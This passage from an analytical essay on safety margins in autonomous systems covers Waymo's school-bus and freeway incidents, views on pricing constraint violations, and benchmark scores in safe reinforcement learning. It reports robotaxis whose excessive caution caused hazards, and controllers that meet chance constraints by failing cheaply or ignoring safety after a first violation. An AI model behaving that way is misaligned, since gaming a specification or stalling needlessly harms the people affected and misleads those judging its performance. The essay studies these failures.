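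Ludwick's example was a delivery truck blocking a lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. Human drivers generally cross the line to get past, and Waymo's cars now do too. Other changes in behaviour were harder to defend. In September 2025, police near San Francisco stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them.

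In the same month, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

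Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. The updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the bus's way over staying stopped for it.

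The documented cause of the violations is a prediction error that set one precaution against another. The violations overlapped in time with the move to assertive driving, and both involve cars trying not to obstruct traffic, but the recall report doesn't mention that move. According to the report, the feature existed before the August release without causing this behaviour. Making a car more careful about blocking a bus can make it less careful about passing one, so describing the whole car as more or less cautious is too simple.

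The violations also continued after the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 by late January 2026, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

In one of the Austin incidents, the cautious rule worked as designed and a person made the mistake. According to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on 12 January. It asked a remote employee in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A confirmation check adds safety only if the person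 is more reliable than the car at answering the question, and in this case the car would have done better to stay stopped.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times article *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The causes of the later incidents are still under investigation.

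The counts alone don't give a rate of violations. Waymo says that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, but in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had to ask how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and what criteria allow a car to proceed past one. Much of the public evidence exists only because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing traffic, so a cautious rule's failures may never become public where there are no cameras.

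### When stopping is dangerous

Standing still is safe in many of the simulated tasks, but on a road a stationary car can itself be a hazard.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, because there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it safely. After more than two minutes, a fifth tried to pass and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

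Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes this crash in a review of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Most involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymos were at fault, the mistake was almost always excessive caution. In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where the law required it to stop. These figures therefore don't show that caution caused most of the crashes.

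In April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads the cars might slow for such water without stopping, but doesn't explain why. A car that stops in a fast lane could be hit from behind, and one that continues could lose control in the water, so a rule that always favours the same action will sometimes lead to the more dangerous one.

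As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Like Google's narrower operating range, this restriction creates a margin by excluding conditions that the system may handle badly. It also rules out trips that the cars could previously make, and the recall report does not estimate how many.

The same approach can exclude driverless cars from a whole class of roads. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had entered construction zones, and resumed them in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, after three of them entered another closed construction area and a fourth tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*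 reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change routes, journey lengths and fares. If Waymo published journey times from before and after the ban, the difference would directly measure the restriction's effect on performance.

### Comparisons with human drivers

The best-known figures on driverless cars compare them with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymos had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in four US cities, counting only crashes to which police would normally respond. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that the study leaves out incidents in which Waymos blocked emergency vehicles or passed school buses. The study would therefore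 have missed most of the harm from the power cut.

The study compares Waymo's whole system, including its sensors, reaction times and choice of routes, with human drivers, so even a complete count would not measure the effect of a safety margin. Measuring that effect requires comparing Waymos that differ only in how cautious they are, and the published data include no such group.

Waymo could vary how readily its cars ask for confirmation and record the delays, violations and crashes at each setting. Assigning the settings to individual cars at random would not be enough, because all the cars share remote staff and many share streets. In a power cut, the cars that ask more often would lengthen the queue for the others, and if one stopped in an intersection, it would also hold up the cars behind it. The two groups would then show similar delays even if the cautious setting had caused nearly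 all of them. A fairer trial would give every car in a city the same setting, change it from week to week, and use separate remote staff for each city. It could measure the danger that appeared in San Francisco only if a large power cut occurred under each setting.

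## Comparing a margin's price with the harm of violations

A designer who knows how much a margin reduces return still has to decide whether having fewer violations is worth it. The answer depends on whether the designer treats a violation as a loss like any other, as something allowed up to a set limit, or as something that must never happen.

### Three views of violations

On the trade-off view, a controller should accept a violation whenever the gain is larger than the harm. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this seems reasonable. If a building reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the intended 23, the occupants are slightly uncomfortable, and the controller can cool the building again later. The energy saved may well justify the discomfort. Engineers apply this view when they soften a constraint and penalize violations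 of it.

On the budget view, the permitted amount of violation is a specification that someone sets, like the load rating of a lift, and the agent earns as much reward as it can within that limit. The main argument for this view is practical. Eckel and colleagues, who also use heating as an example, point out that it is easier to state comfort as a constraint and minimise energy use than to weigh the two against each other in a single reward.

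Wagner and colleagues think that no violation is acceptable in some domains. In their view, a budget suits battery use or wear and tear, but not collisions between robots and people, because there is "no meaningful notion of an 'acceptable' amount of catastrophic failure".

### The best margin when violations have a price

The trade-off view leads to a rule for the width of a margin. Suppose an agent plans for an expected cost of d − δ and uses all of it, but its estimate is too low by e. Its true cost is d − δ + e, which exceeds the real limit by e − δ whenever e is larger than δ. If each unit of excess does harm h, measured in units of return, the expected total loss is:

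J*(d) − J*(d−δ) + h · E[max(0, e − δ)]

Widening the margin slightly lowers the return at a rate of J*′(d−δ), the slope of the best-return curve at the stricter limit. It also reduces the excess in every case where e is larger than δ, so expected harm falls at a rate of h times the probability of such an error. The total loss is smallest where the two rates are equal:

J*′(d−δ) = h · P(e > δ)

For the delivery robot with three routes, the slope is 0.08 between limits of 15 and 25, and 0.8 between 5 and 15. The table assumes a real limit of 25 and normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

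| Harm per unit of excess | Best margin | Chance of exceeding the limit | Return lost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.3% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 11.6 | 1% | 2.1 | 1.4 |

When the harm is 8, the two rates are never equal, and the best margin is 10, at the kink in the curve. Just below 10, another unit of margin loses 0.08 of return and prevents about 0.18 of harm. Just above 10, it loses 0.8 to prevent the same amount. The best margin stays at 10 for any harm between about 3.5 and 35, so a designer whose estimate of the harm is several times too high or too low could still choose the right margin.

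Making violations a hundred times as harmful less than doubles the best margin, because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. These numbers are only an illustration, and they depend on several assumptions:

- The error does not depend on the policy. Learned cost estimates often break this assumption.
- Errors average zero. If the estimates were 5 units too low on average, the best margins would be 10, 11.4 and 16.6.
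- The return depends on the cost the agent planned for, even when its true cost is different.
- Harm begins at the limit and grows in proportion to the excess.
- The designer knows the slope of the curve and can express harm in units of return.

The assumption that harm begins at the limit is doubtful for many hazards. Suppose every unit of cost does 0.5 of harm, including units within the limit. The robot should then always take the medium route, because it gains 0.8 per unit of cost between 5 and 15 but only 0.08 per unit above 15. Errors that average zero would not change this choice, and neither the limit of 25 nor a margin below it would matter. Someone who holds the trade-off view needs a margin only if harm rises sharply at some point.

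Following the rule can also mean breaking the limit. If the harm is 0.1 per unit, the best margin is −4.2, which means planning for a cost of 29.2. That may be sensible when the limit is on a building's temperature, but a taxi company that found fines cheaper than delays could use the same calculation to justify speeding.

### The price hidden in a specification

A designer who holds the budget view chooses how certain they want to be of meeting the limit, and the spread of the errors then determines the margin. They don't have to put a number on harm. In the same example, 95 per cent certainty requires a margin of 8.2 and lowers the return by 0.7. Certainty of 99 per cent requires a margin of 11.6 and lowers the return by 2.1, three times as much, because the margin has passed the kink.

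Choosing a required percentage implies a value for harm, even if nobody states it, and we can find that value by applying the rule in reverse. A margin of 8.2 is best if each unit of excess does harm of 1.6, and a margin of 11.6 is best if each unit does harm of 80. Raising the requirement from 95 to 99 per cent therefore amounts to treating violations as 50 times more harmful, which a designer who sees only the two percentages is unlikely to realise.

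A policy also gains nothing under the specification by staying well below the limit. At a limit of 25, the delivery robot's fast trips add 10 units of cost and only 0.8 of return compared with always taking the medium route. If the danger is real, most people would probably prefer the medium route, but the more dangerous policy ranks higher under the specification. This matters more when the limit is a convention, like the limit of 25 in Safety Gym.

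A practical advantage of the budget view is that outsiders can check whether a system meets a published limit. It would be much harder for them to check whether a company had weighed harm against profit correctly, and the company could revise its estimate of the harm whenever the limit became inconvenient.

### When a ban is cheap and when it is not

In its idealised form, Wagner and colleagues' algorithm puts the lowest attainable cost ahead of any return. The delivery robot's lowest attainable cost is 5, so it always takes the slow route and earns nothing. It gives up the medium route's return of 8 to avoid 10 units of cost, even if those units do almost no harm.

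A margin also cannot guarantee that the limit holds if errors have no upper bound. The robot cannot keep a margin wider than 20, and a normally distributed error would exceed that in about 3 cases in 100,000. On a road, stopping can be as dangerous as driving on, so a ban on violations may not determine what a car should do.

A ban is easier to defend where safe behaviour still earns a good return. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded a person steering robots by keyboard in four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The recorded episodes contained no constraint violations. On Goal, Circle and Button, the person's return was 41 to 72 per cent of the return of SAC trained without a constraint. On Push with the Car robot, the person's return was 7.46, compared with 1.50 for SAC.

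The person may have seen more of the scene than the robot's sensors detect, and the recordings may leave out failed attempts. The recordings still suggest that a fair return is possible on some of these tasks without any violations.

Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment because their own agents still violated the constraint on the harder tasks. Until those safeguards work perfectly, designers must choose between policies that violate the constraint at different rates, and calling every violation unacceptable doesn't help them choose.

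### Scores that combine return and safety

Researchers often rank algorithms by a single score. Any score that combines return and violations determines how much return offsets a violation, even if nobody chose that amount deliberately.

Papadopoulos and Vouros divide the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage of return lost, both measured against unconstrained SAC. They use this score to evaluate SafeQIL, their method for learning from safe demonstrations without access to the cost signal. Wagner and colleagues use a "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The comparison below also uses Eckel and colleagues' longest-run score, averaged over the worst tenth of training batches. In each row of the table, two measures rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

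| Task | Agents compared | Measure favouring the first agent | Measure favouring the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, Car | SAC-GAIL and SafeQIL | Cost reduction per return lost: 0.68 and 0.64 | Pessimistic version of the same score: 0.34 and 0.39 |
| Goal, Point | FOCOPS and SB-TRPO | Safe reward: 2.2 and 1.6 | Violation-free episodes: 34% and 68% |
| Circle, Point | TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian | Cost after training: 74.7 and 182.4 | Longest-run score late in training: 0.58 and 0.21 |

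On Button, SAC-GAIL, a method that imitates the demonstrations, lost slightly less return per unit of safety than SafeQIL, but its results varied more between training runs. SafeQIL ranks ahead in the pessimistic version, which adds one standard deviation to the cost and subtracts one standard deviation from the return. With only three runs per method, the standard deviations are very uncertain, so neither ranking is reliable.

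Agents with the same score can also behave very differently. On Circle, two settings of ICRL, a method that infers constraints from demonstrations, both scored 1.06. One had a return of 28.4 and a safety cost of 177.9, while the other had a return of 8.2 and a safety cost of 34.1. The score doesn't include a cost limit, so it doesn't reflect this roughly fivefold difference in safety cost.

The score fails when a safer policy also earns a higher return. On Push, the person's cost was 100 per cent lower than SAC's and their return was 397 per cent higher. Their loss of return is therefore negative, which gives them a score of −0.25, lower than every algorithm tested.

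The safe reward has a different weakness, which is that an agent can make up for unsafe episodes by earning more in its safe ones. FOCOPS had half as many violation-free episodes as SB-TRPO but earned much more in each of them, so it scored higher. It would have been named the best on this task if Wagner and colleagues had not excluded agents with fewer than 50 per cent violation-free episodes. The score can also reward violations when returns are negative. C-TRPO's average return on Goal was −2.5, but its safe reward was −2.2, because its unsafe episodes counted as zero. An agent that violated the constraint in every episode would score zero and rank above C-TRPO.

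On Circle, the two measures disagree partly because they cover different periods. The cost describes the final policy, while the longest-run score covers the last third of training. TRPO-Lagrangian also trained on batches of 20 episodes, while SAC-Lagrangian's batches had one. The score uses the longest run in each batch, so TRPO-Lagrangian had more chances to produce a long one, which probably inflated its score.

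Short runs don't always mean safe behaviour. In a simpler task, agents had to navigate around a circular danger zone, with a cost limit of 5. TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the zone and ended with a cost of 9.39. It still had the lowest longest-run score of five algorithms late in training, because the direct path is short. A version of SAC with a barrier term had a worse score, although it ended with a cost of 0.50. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading their score together with the cost.

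### Cheap failures under a chance constraint

A chance constraint limits how many runs may fail, but not what happens in a failed run. If failed runs count towards average performance, a controller can improve its average by failing in ways that reduce performance less.

Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first takes no effort and always fails, while the second takes an effort of 1 and succeeds half the time. At least 25 per cent of runs must succeed. The standard approach minimises average effort over all runs, so it picks each action half the time and succeeds in exactly 25 per cent of runs. Always taking the second action would double the success rate, and each successful run would still take an effort of 1.

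They then simulated a robot that had 15 steps to reach a target without entering an obstacle, and had to succeed in at least 60 per cent of runs. Effort was the sum of the speeds the controller commanded. The paper calls this "cost", but it does not measure danger. The table compares the standard controller with a corrected one in four environments.

| Environment | Effort, all runs | Effort, failed runs | Effort, successful runs |
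|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 to 12.53 | 0.96 to 6.85 | 16.38 to 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 9.46 to 11.39 | 0.68 to 6.75 | 16.23 to 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 to 10.16 | 0.72 to 6.83 | 13.30 to 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 to 5.93 | 0.73 to 4.10 | 9.21 to 7.04 |

In the simple environment, the standard controller's failed runs took an average effort of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for successful ones. In most of the failed runs, the robot stayed near its starting point, which counted as a failure because it never reached the target. The controller was allowed to fail in some runs, and it saved effort by doing so.

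The correction counts only the effort of successful runs. If it averaged over all of them, a controller could lower the average by steering the robot into an obstacle during a high-effort run. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the controller leave out some successful high-effort runs too, as long as the successful runs it counts make up 60 per cent of all runs. The controller then gains nothing by making a run fail. It has to keep track of the effort used so far, which adds a dimension to the problem and makes it slower to solve.

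The benefit varied widely between environments. In the simple environment, effort over all runs rose by 27 per cent, and effort in successful runs fell by only 1 per cent. In the environment with ball-shaped obstacles, successful runs took 24 per cent less effort, and the overall average barely changed. When Schmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of an exact method on a grid, the result was worse in every environment except the simple one. In the environment with the slit, the learned controller did not take the shortcut, and its successful runs took as much effort as the standard controller's.

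The correction also changed how the robot failed, which was now mostly by passing too close to obstacles rather than by staying near the start. The experiment counts both failures equally, but a delivery company wouldn't, because a robot that never sets out makes a parcel late, while one that hits something may need repairs or injure someone. The corrected controller could therefore do more harm while meeting the same requirement. Schmid and colleagues had in mind catastrophic failures, such as an aircraft crash, after which the flight's fuel use no longer matters. For deliveries, separate limits on collisions and missed deliveries would be safer.

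The measured price of a margin also depends on which runs are counted. Under the standard approach, a stricter success requirement steadily raised average effort across all runs, but only because the robot stayed at the start less often. The effort of successful runs did not change. Under the corrected approach, raising the success rate from 46 to 96 per cent in the environment with the slit increased the effort of successful runs by 37 per cent, because the robot had to go around the obstacle instead of through the slit.

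*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows a related problem. When a constraint limits only the probability of ever having a violation, the best policy ignores safety after the first one, because the run already counts as a failure however many more follow. In the paper's simulation, a vehicle was allowed to hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of runs. It hit the obstacle in 4.5 per cent, and in those runs it then took whichever path was best for performance.

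They suggest that this explains why their controller had a lower average penalty than a predictive controller, 528 compared with 672. But there were too few failed runs to explain most of the difference. Even if the 4.5 per cent of runs that failed had incurred no penalty, the rest would have averaged about 553, still well below 672. Most of the advantage must have another source, perhaps the 10-second limit on the predictive controller's computing time, which often forced it to use a poor plan near the obstacle.

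Ignoring safety after a violation does no harm if the violation ends the run. But if a vehicle has only scraped a wall, every further contact adds damage. Designers could discourage this behavior by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, in addition to imposing the chance constraint.

### Harm that is difficult to price

A limit on average cost lets safe episodes make up for unsafe ones. That is reasonable for a building that is sometimes too warm, but not for a robot that could be wrecked, because later safe trips can't undo the loss. Suppose the delivery robot is irreplaceable and has 10,000 trips left, each with a return of 8. Wrecking it would lose a return of 80,000. The fast route earns 2 more than the medium one, so it is worth taking only if it raises the probability of a wreck by less than 1 in 40,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is that low would take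 about 120,000 trips without a wreck, 12 times as many as the robot has left.

When tests are too short to count the worst events, the choice of margin depends on assumptions about them. Suppose each unit of excess cost causes harm of 800. With the normally distributed errors used earlier, the best margin is 15.5, and the robot still earns more than the harm it is expected to do. Now suppose a sensor fault multiplies the error's standard deviation by ten on one trip in 100. The best margin becomes 20, the widest possible. The robot then earns nothing, and the expected harm is still about 92 per trip, so the company should repair the sensor or withdraw the robot. A test of 100 trips has a 37 per cent chance of containing no faulty trip, in which case its results would support the margin of 15.5.

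The calculation also changes when other people bear the harm. Suppose each unit of excess does harm of 80, but the company bears only a tenth of it. The company will choose a margin of 10 instead of 11.6. Its return rises by 1.3 per trip, and the expected harm rises by 2.0, nearly all of which falls on other people. If the company bears only a hundredth, it will choose a margin of 6.4, and the expected harm rises from 1.4 to 18.9 per trip.

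Caution can also cause losses for other people, as when Waymo's stationary cars held up traffic in San Francisco and one blocked a fire truck. A company that counts only its own lost fares underestimates both the price of its margin and the harm of violations. Its margin could therefore be too wide or too narrow, depending on which it underestimates more.
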